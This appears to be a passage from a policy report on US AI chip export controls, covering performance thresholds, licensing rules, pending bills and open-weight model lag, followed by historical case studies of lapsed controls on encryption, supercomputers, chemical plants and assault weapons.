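### Does this chip need a licence?

The rule scores each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so both give the same score. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main limit as 4,800.

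AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists Nvidia's H200 at 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The chip's score is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830, which is 3.3 times the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, on arthurchiao.art, lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations a second, so its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is less than half the limit.

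A chip that scores below 4,800 may still need a licence, because a buyer could build a supercomputer from many small chips. To cover this, the rule also measures performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores between 2,400 and 4,800 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one that scores 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. It falls below the first test's TPP threshold by 32 points and the second test's density threshold by about 0.3, so Nvidia evidently designed it to fit the rule.

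| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 times |
| H200 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 3.3 times |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). At that pace, the H20 is nearly four years behind the H200, and a chip exactly at the limit is about two and a half years behind. But these figures exaggerate the delay to a Chinese developer, who can buy seven H20s in place of one H200. Doing so requires more money, electricity and engineering effort.

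TPP is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs a finished model, because that depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's processing performance but more than 80 per cent of its memory speed. In April 2025 Commerce told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. That summer it relented, in return for the 15 per cent share of revenue described earlier.

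### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It also added the weights of the most capable closed models to the Commerce Control List as 4E091. Gomes notes that this control excluded models with published weights, so it covered a narrow class of models and missed most open development.

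The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often describe the announcement as a repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Until then, companies didn't know whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. The regulations also still contained an unenforced control on model weights when Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic in June.

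### The H200 decision

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Commerce implemented this in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials had previously refused such licences by default. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, only just qualifies.

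The rule allows exports to China only of chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit the limit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The seller must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, and its shipments of any chip to China can't exceed half the number it has shipped to American customers.

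By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If the buyers had received all 880,000, they could have built eight data centres of 100,000 chips, which is the higher of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model.

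None of those chips had shipped by that date. The licences allowed sales but didn't guarantee them. Buyers may have disliked the conditions, Beijing may have discouraged them from buying, or Nvidia may have preferred to serve other customers. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Any study that dates the relaxation of the controls from the December announcement will therefore include at least five months in which no chips arrived under the new licences.

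### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country. A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule is meant to stop circumvention "through remote computing arrangements" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

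Dividing the limit of 12 million by the H200's score gives about 758 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would take ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. A run of 10²⁵, the European threshold, would take a little over a year. Chinese customers could therefore run or adapt a model within the limit, but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

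A customer might try to rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The rule adds together the chips at sites that share work over a network, so the customer would need a licence to combine them for one training run. It looks easier to stay within the limit by running separate copies of a finished model at each site.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts using its existing chips to serve a large Chinese customer, it needs permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes the exporter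 knew of a forbidden use.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too, though American-owned recipients are exempt if they report. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Officials will consider data-centre applications case by case, so none of this is a complete ban, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out. Systems that recommend products and videos are also exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same chips can train a language model, so inspectors would have to check how they are used.

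The rule controls the chips but not their rental. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

### The bills in the defence package

The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the defence bill, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Reports disagree on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that an updated version would make it permanent, while Eastland reported days later that it would last at least 18 months. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor, said the version in the Senate's defence bill would extend the existing policy for 18 months. An article on Banks's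 website says the Senate had cut this from two years. The 18-month figure is better supported, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and it could differ.

If the past trend continues, the best American chip will be about twice as fast after 18 months. Even if China could buy Blackwell chips freely on the day the ban ended, they would be an older generation by then.

The ban wouldn't necessarily stop sales of the H200, which have caused the most argument. According to PRIA, which summarises bills, the Senate version creates a "restricted" class for chips that score 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell chips but not the H200. The administration already refuses to sell Blackwells to China, so the immediate effect would be small. The main change would be that a president could no longer reverse the policy with a new regulation, as Trump did for the H200.

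The House version, as introduced, would also give Congress at least 30 days to block certain licences. PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists memory speed among the bill's criteria for covered chips, with a threshold of 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20 is well above that, so the bill would cover a chip that passed Commerce's 2023 test. But Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in most cases legislators would get only advance notice and a chance to object.

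The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to report their location or keep track of stock. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the act that Huizenga offered in June, would begin with a government assessment of the possible methods. The industry had said tracking might be infeasible, but Nvidia announced in the week of Huang's Senate hearing that it would require many overseas cloud customers to use its own location software.

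The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. American officials would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, home to the main suppliers, and would impose controls on foreign companies if the talks failed. An earlier draft barred those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one allows it with American permission. That is a significant concession, because the machines need regular maintenance and a ban on servicing could have reduced the output of existing factories.

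The House passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, without comparable chip provisions, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an AI safety advocate put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent. A Brookings Institution researcher told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending. The Chinese embassy condemned the plan in July as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

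### What the controls have done to China's computing

There is decent evidence that the controls make computing scarcer for Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. The licence applications support his account, since Chinese companies would hardly seek hundreds of thousands of H200s if they could get equivalents at home. Applications are weaker evidence than signed orders, though, because Commerce estimates that the basic form takes only about half an hour to complete.

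Smuggling offsets some of the shortage. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is about 28 times the number of chips moved by a network that the Justice Department broke up in 2025, which handled about 5,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of the range but could supply several frontier training runs at the high end.

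There is no comparable public figure for the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The Commerce Department may soon have one, because exporters must now keep records of how data centres check their customers.

It is much harder to estimate how much further Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls. The 2022 rule applied to all of China on the same day, so there are no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks later and set off a rush for chips everywhere, which makes a comparison with China before the rule almost useless. No other country is a close comparison either, because none has a similar combination of AI talent, state money and domestic chip production. Chinese companies could also stockpile chips whenever they expected tighter controls, so part of each rule's effect was to increase their chip purchases before it began.

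A researcher can instead model how many chips China would have bought in an open market, but the result depends on assumptions about Chinese demand, Nvidia's supply and Beijing's willingness to rely on a foreign company. Such a model could have been badly wrong about the 880,000 unshipped chips, because most people would have assumed that American approval was the main obstacle to those sales.

Better data would help with part of the problem. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have ordered an official assessment of AI chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, including the chips' speed, manufacturing cost and ability to run AI models. Such an assessment would at least show what Chinese developers are using in place of Nvidia's products.

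### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmakers?

According to figures in Townhall, Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China rose by roughly 90 per cent in a year, to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Losing Nvidia as a competitor probably helped, as opponents of export controls argue, but the AI boom would have increased Huawei's sales anyway.

A control can reduce China's computing at first and increase it later. Suppose that without controls China would import 500,000 advanced chips a year and make 300,000 of its own, and its domestic output would grow by 40 per cent a year. With controls it imports none, but domestic output grows by 80 per cent a year. These numbers are invented, and all the chips are assumed to be equally good.

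| Year | Chips added without controls | Chips added with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 920,000 | 540,000 |
| 3 | 1,088,000 | 972,000 |
| 4 | 1,323,000 | 1,750,000 |
| 5 | 1,652,000 | 3,149,000 |

Under the controls, China adds fewer chips each year for the first three years, and its total stays smaller for four. By the end of the fifth year, its total is larger than it would have been in an open market. If the controls raise domestic growth only to 50 per cent, China's yearly additions don't exceed those in an open market until the sixth year.

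Both cases assume that Chinese factories can expand as fast as demand allows. A ban on chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many chips it can make for them. The argument that controls help Chinese rivals is therefore stronger against a chip ban alone than against the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts together.

The effect of selling chips can also be measured in months. Assuming that a Huawei chip does half the work of an H200, Huawei's output in the first half of 2026 equals about 286,000 H200s. The 880,000 approved chips would then match roughly 18 months of Huawei's production at that rate. If they had all arrived, the licences could have undone a large part of what the controls had gained. Controls can gain a country a year or two even if they don't keep it ahead for ever. Lawfare published an essay calling it a fallacy that denial keeps the United States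 ahead, which may well be right about permanent leadership.

### How long a capability stays scarce

Chip controls slow the training of new models. A restriction on a finished model, such as Lutnick's letter or the limits on Mythos Preview, keeps its abilities scarce only until somebody publishes an equivalent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks.

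The gap can also be measured in performance. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the most powerful open-weight models perform about 15 per cent worse than closed ones. Even a gap of this size could matter a great deal if the missing ability is the one an attacker needs. A lag in months is more useful for policy because defenders can use it to estimate when to expect the ability.

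The lag is an average over past models, and a new model can be well above the trend, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. If AISI's range holds, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview's cyber abilities between August and November, but matching a model so far above the trend may take longer. Developers also sometimes train their models to do well on public tests, so an open model can match a closed one on a benchmark before it does in practice.

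Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including the makers of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. A four-month lag after four years of chip controls shows that the controls have not kept frontier abilities out of public reach for long. It doesn't prove that they failed, because without them the lag might have been two months, or Chinese models might be ahead.

Limits on computing power delay a developer less than one might expect, as the efficiency figures Barnett collected show. A developer with a fifth of the computing power that a frontier model needed can wait for better methods to cut the requirement to a fifth. This takes about 18 months if methods improve threefold a year, and less than five months if they improve sixtyfold. The wait is shorter if the developer gets more chips in the meantime.

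Open developers may also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. If the accusation is right, keeping a new model from the public delays its imitators as well as its users, and open models should lag further behind when companies release their best models only to trusted partners. Researchers could use the limited releases of 2026 to test this, by comparing how quickly open developers match Mythos 5 with how quickly they match models that were sold to the public.

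Most of the waits that the US government has imposed or requested are shorter than the lag between closed and open models, which Epoch estimates at four months. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview, and Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get a model. A government could make the partner stage longer, but once an open equivalent exists, restricting the closed model mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

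### After the weights are published

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Controls on chips can limit how many copies of a published model somebody runs at once, which matters for a campaign against thousands of targets, but they can't keep a patient attacker from running a single copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and an H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs eight H200s to load one model. At about $30,000 each, the eight chips cost $240,000, which is too much for most individuals but not for a criminal gang or a small company. Eight is also about a hundredth of the number of chips that triggers the November rule. Compressed versions need less hardware, and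 anyone can rent eight chips for an afternoon.

A government can also pressure the companies that distribute a model. Lawfare describes proposals to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. If the main websites removed a model, casual users would have more trouble finding it and businesses would probably stop using it. Somebody planning a crime could still get a copy from a foreign site or from someone who had downloaded it, so the burden would fall mostly on legitimate users.

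An export control is an awkward tool for this purpose because it governs what leaves the United States or reaches foreign persons, not Chinese models that Americans download. It fits American open models better, but according to a Just Security article, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and the control would do little about misuse by Americans. According to another Just Security article, shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models without slowing China. That shift seems likely among users who can't afford closed models or don't want to depend on them. But this is an argument against a ban by one country, and it would be much weaker if China agreed to similar limits.

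A government can still act before a model is published. It can require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, give defenders early access, and hold back the weights until defenders have had time to use that access. A Tech Policy Press contributor who calls banning open models a terrible idea still wants developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Z.AI voluntarily followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3. American law can impose these steps on American developers, but the US government has much less influence over when a company in Beijing publishes.

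### What a few months are worth

A short delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. The large uplift that Parry's forecasters imagined would add about $4 billion a year in expected losses. If a restriction prevented all of those losses, a four-month delay would be worth about $1.3 billion and a seven-month delay about $2.3 billion. A restriction that costs more than this needs another benefit to justify it, such as better defences that outlast it.

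Four months is long enough to build some defences but not others. A browser maker with early access to a model can find flaws, write repairs and send them to most of its users well within that time. Hospitals are slower: if 5 per cent of them fix their systems each month, as in the earlier example, four months protects a fifth of them and seven months about a third. Toner's adaptation buffer works for defenders like the browser maker but mostly fails those like the hospitals, unless the government pays for faster repairs.

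Biological defences take even longer. The DNA screening policy that the government published in November doesn't take full effect until October 2027, eleven months later. An open-weight lag of four months would end long before then. For threats like these, restricting one company's model can't give defenders enough time by itself. Getting enough time also requires slowing the training of equivalent models, persuading other developers not to publish them, or starting on the defences earlier.

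## What happened when such laws were lifted or lapsed

The United States has several times stopped restricting something it once treated as dangerous. Officials relaxed the controls on encryption and fast computers in stages as the technology spread. Two other laws, on chemical plant security and assault weapons, expired on dates that Congress had written into them. The costs of these laws are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell how much harm they prevented.

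### Encryption

Governments had broken enemy codes in the Second World War and wanted to keep doing so. At first, few people outside armies and embassies needed ciphers. In 1954 the United States put encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons.

By the 1960s banks needed encryption to protect money transfers, and by the 1990s online shoppers needed it too. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies spread over the internet. The following year an agreement between the National Security Agency and the software industry made it easy for companies to export products with 40-bit keys.

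A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, so an attacker who tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long.

| Key length | Time at a billion keys a second | Time at a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | 1 second |
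| 56 bits | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | about 10²² years | about 10¹⁹ years |

If computers double in speed every 18 months, a limit of 56 bits moves from the middle column to the right-hand one in about 15 years, even if the law doesn't change. An attacker with money can break a 56-bit key sooner. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found one in 56 hours.

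The FBI and the National Security Agency wanted to keep the export controls on encryption. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, argued that police with a warrant could tap a drug dealer's phone but couldn't use a conversation they couldn't decipher. No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption within the United States, but companies disliked making two versions of a product, so the export limits also weakened the encryption they sold to Americans. Freeh wanted key recovery, in which somebody keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority.

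In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery by the end of 1998. Few customers wanted a product that gave a third party access to their keys, and foreign firms didn't have to offer one. Under pressure from lost sales, foreign competition and several lawsuits, Commerce let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review, starting in January 2000. It also lifted most restrictions on published source code. Some rules remain, including a licence requirement for encryption designed for military use.

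Freeh was right that encryption would obstruct wiretaps, though it took longer than he feared. Until 2012, the annual reports of the federal courts' administrative office listed no wiretap in which encryption had kept the content from investigators. They listed four that year, and hundreds a year by 2019. These counts probably miss many cases, because investigators seldom apply for a wiretap they expect to be useless. But most of the trouble by then came from phones and messaging apps that encrypt by default, which an export rule would not have stopped Americans from using.

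### The ciphers that outlived the rule

The old limits also did harm after they ended. In the 1990s Netscape published an American edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The American edition was so inconvenient to get that most people, even in the United States, used the weaker one. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not sort its users by nationality and shut out everyone.

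Websites had to support the weak "export-grade" ciphers to serve those browsers, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. A browser and a website agree on a cipher when they first connect. An attacker between them, for instance on a café's wireless network, could alter that exchange so that the website used a 512-bit export-grade key, which a flaw in several browsers made them accept. (Keys of this type need to be much longer than the ones in the table, because mathematicians have faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.) Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and the attacker could then read or change the traffic.

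A scan by University of Michigan researchers found that more than a third of encrypted sites with browser-trusted certificates would accept the weak keys. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a related attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, and found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of those sites relied on the same published number, so after a week of computing an attacker could break individual connections to them in about a minute each. The two figures cover different groups of sites, and neither is a count of victims. The rule was meant to help American agencies read foreign traffic, but American websites were still vulnerable because of it 15 years after the government gave it up.

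Encryption controls had become obsolete by 2000. Criminals could by then get strong encryption free from many countries, so the controls mostly weakened the products of people who obeyed them. This does not show that the controls were useless in 1960, when few people could have built a good cipher without help.

### High-performance computers

The controls on fast computers also depended on a speed threshold that became outdated. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, examined the controls repeatedly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials thought fast computers could help a foreign state with nuclear weapons, codebreaking, conventional weapons and military operations. But they had worked out how particular countries might use the machines, and what speeds those countries would need, only for nuclear weapons.

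The US government measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia needed a licence for any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. GAO reported that the limit had reached 28,000 by August 2000. In January 2002, President Bush announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

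| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Compared with 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 times |

If the limit had not been raised, the rule would soon have covered ordinary office equipment. In 1999 Apple's advertising boasted that the government classed one of its desktop computers, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. But ordinary progress doesn't explain the whole rise. A computer that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become 16 times as fast between 1996 and 2002, while the limit rose 27-fold. Most of that increase came at the end, when the limit rose almost sevenfold in 17 months, a period in which computers improving at that pace would not quite have doubled in speed.

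Officials had other reasons. IT World Canada reports that the Bush administration expected machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to become widely available in early 2002, and thought foreign companies would sell such systems if American ones couldn't. The administration also pointed to clustering, in which a buyer links many small computers to do the work of a large one. A licence requirement for large machines does little to stop a laboratory from buying a few hundred small ones and linking them.

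GAO accepted that clustering was spreading computing power, but it repeatedly found that presidents had not justified raising the limits. A companion report to its 1998 study (GAO 1998) traced the 1996 relaxation to a Stanford University study that lacked evidence that fast computers had become uncontrollable. When the administration raised the limit again in 1999, it called computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", though no law or regulation defined either term. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) objected that the president's report on the January 2001 increase omitted some militarily significant uses of computers at the new speeds. GAO also thought the case for the 2002 increase relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations.

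These criticisms don't show that the old limits worked. GAO asked what a hostile state could do with a faster computer, but the White House kept addressing how easily that state could buy one. A government needs both answers. If a 190,000-MTOPS machine would have given China no new dangerous capability, raising the limit was harmless even if only American companies made such machines. If the machine would have filled a gap in a weapons programme, keeping it scarce for a few months might have been worthwhile.

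Sales after the first relaxation give some evidence of harm. The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for determining whether a buyer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several fast computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required companies to notify the Commerce Department before such sales, and GAO later examined 938 proposed exports to buyers believed to be civilian.

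The controls existed to prevent sales like the Russian ones, so loosening them had a downside. It is harder to say how much the laboratories gained from the computers, because the evidence is in Russian weapons files that American auditors cannot read. The gain may have been small, since the United States designed its first hydrogen bombs on computers far slower than a 1990s desktop, and Russia already had thousands of warheads.

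GAO had recommended that a panel of experts consider alternatives to MTOPS, and in 2006 the government replaced it with a new measure and set the limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Commerce faced the same difficulty when it returned to performance limits for AI chips in 2022. A fixed limit on chip speed gets stricter as chips improve, because it covers a growing share of what companies sell. The training thresholds in AI laws become less strict as training methods improve.

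### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them where they were stored. Congress authorised the programme in 2006, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. A site holding more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it. If CISA judged the site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and have people with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watch list.

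The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme expired on 28 July 2023, although almost everyone involved wanted to keep it. Congress had already extended it four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409 to 1 that July to extend it for another two years. Axios (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the senators left for their summer break without renewing the programme.

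According to CISA's figures from the time, the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, and companies had been submitting roughly 9,000 names a month for vetting. At that rate, about 108,000 people who would have been vetted in the first year after the lapse were not. This figure doesn't show how many were dangerous, and most were surely ordinary employees and contractors. In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA told companies that it could no longer inspect them or require them to follow their security plans, though it encouraged them to keep their protections in place.

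Jen Easterly, CISA's director, told Bloomberg Law that the risk grew with every day without the programme (*Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). The companies' support is stronger evidence than hers, because they had to pay for the fences and paperwork, while an agency head can be expected to defend her own programme. The National Association of Chemical Distributors complained that the lapse had left sites to face national security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Companies can't search the terrorist watch list themselves, even if they hire guards. Supporters also argue that the remaining federal rules on chemical plants deal with accidents and do little to stop sabotage.

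The main arguments against restoring CFATS are that it may duplicate other regulation and that nobody has shown how much it reduced the risk. Some sites have presumably kept most of their security because they had already paid for it or because their insurers expect it. If so, the danger from the lapse grows slowly, as equipment wears out and managers cut budgets.

Industry associations have kept pressing Congress to revive the programme, according to 3E, a company that sells chemical safety information. The programme was still lapsed in the summer of 2025. Whether Congress restored it during 2026 is unconfirmed.

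### Why a quiet period proves little

No terrorist attack on a formerly covered site became publicly known in the first two years after CFATS lapsed. Such attacks are so rare that a few years without one are likely with or without the programme, so their absence doesn't show that the country didn't need it.

Suppose the lapse tripled the chance of a major attack, from 1 per cent a year with the programme to 3 per cent without it. The chance of three years without a major attack would then be 91 per cent (0.97³), compared with 97 per cent (0.99³) if the programme had continued. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the lapse had tripled the risk or left it at 1 per cent would learn almost nothing from three such years, and should still put the chance that it tripled at 48 per cent.

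If the chance of an attack is q every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. An observer can rule out a given q with the usual 95 per cent confidence once that figure falls below 5 per cent. For a q of 3 per cent, this takes 99 years without an attack. Three such years rule out only an annual chance above 63 per cent, which is higher than anyone had suggested.

A programme may be worth its cost even if its effect is too small to detect. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, raising its yearly chance from 1 to 3 per cent adds $200 million a year in expected losses. Preventing that increase could justify a modest programme, although it would take more than a lifetime to collect enough data to confirm the effect.

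The same arithmetic weakens the case for crediting CFATS with the absence of attacks before 2023. On these assumptions, there was a 63 per cent chance that 15 years would pass without an attack even if the programme had done nothing. An attack would be more informative than a quiet period, but still not conclusive. One attack in the three years after the lapse should move the person who began at even odds to about 75 per cent.

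Thefts of listed chemicals, failed inspections, and watch-list matches among job applicants would provide better evidence than attacks, because they are more common and tend to precede attacks. CISA collected much of this information through CFATS, but its power to require the reports expired with the rest of the program, which removed the best way to find out whether the program's protection mattered.

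### The assault weapons ban

There is more data on the federal assault weapons ban, because mass shootings are much more common in the United States than attacks on chemical plants. Congress passed the ban in 1994, after several massacres with semi-automatic rifles, which fire one shot per trigger pull and load the next round automatically.

The ban prohibited making or selling certain semi-automatic weapons and magazines holding more than ten rounds. It named some models and also covered any rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a protruding pistol grip. Manufacturers removed features and went on selling otherwise similar rifles, much as Nvidia later redesigned its chips to fit American export limits. People could also keep the weapons and magazines they already owned, so the supply shrank slowly.

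A sunset clause ended the ban after ten years. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The Senate then rejected the whole bill, the House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired that September. Gun-control groups wanted to keep the ban, while gun owners' groups opposed it as a burden on millions of people who would never shoot anyone.

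Lundberg (2024), in *Public Mass Shootings*, counted shootings in public places that killed at least four people besides the attacker. There were 55 from 1966 to 1994 (1.9 a year), 34 in the ten years of the ban (3.4 a year), and 95 from 2005 to 2022 (5.3 a year). The raw rate was higher under the ban than before it, so the case for the ban depends on the trend. On a five-year moving average, the yearly number rose by 0.10 a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 a year during it, and rose by 0.20 a year afterwards. By extending these trends, Lundberg estimated that the ban had prevented about five shootings and that keeping it would have prevented up to 38 more by 2022.

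The figure of 38 is uncertain, partly because it assumes that a decline observed over ten years would have continued for another 18. The 53 data points are also moving averages in which neighbouring points share four of their five years, so they cover only about 11 separate five-year periods. The ban started and ended everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected area for comparison. Lundberg acknowledges that gun sales rose and the internet changed how killers find publicity at about the time the ban ended. In the study's favour, shootings with assault weapons or large magazines account for the change in trend, while the number of other shootings stayed fairly flat.

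### What RAND can and cannot conclude

The research organisation RAND spent ten years reviewing studies of gun laws. The final edition of its review draws on 207 studies of 18 types of policy (RAND, 2026). NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, opposes bans on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines. Its *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) quotes RAND as finding the evidence inconclusive on whether assault weapon bans affect homicides or mass shootings. It also quotes RAND as finding "limited evidence" that bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings and the deaths they cause.

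These verdicts of "inconclusive" are judgements about the studies, but NRA-ILA treats them as proof that the bans don't work. Andrew Morral, who led RAND's project, wrote in *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (RAND, 2022) that failing to find a significant effect usually means a study was too weak to tell whether there was one. He added that mass shootings are so rare, and vary so much from year to year, that researchers could miss even a fairly strong effect.

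The ban's effect would have to be large to be detectable in Lundberg's count of 34 public mass shootings in the decade. If the ban prevented a fifth of shootings, there would have been 42 or 43 without it. If shootings occur independently, chance alone typically moves such a total up or down by about 6.5, the square root of 42.5. The ban's effect would be only 1.3 times that, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The ban would have had to prevent roughly 30 per cent of shootings for researchers to detect its effect, and that assumes they knew how many to expect without it.

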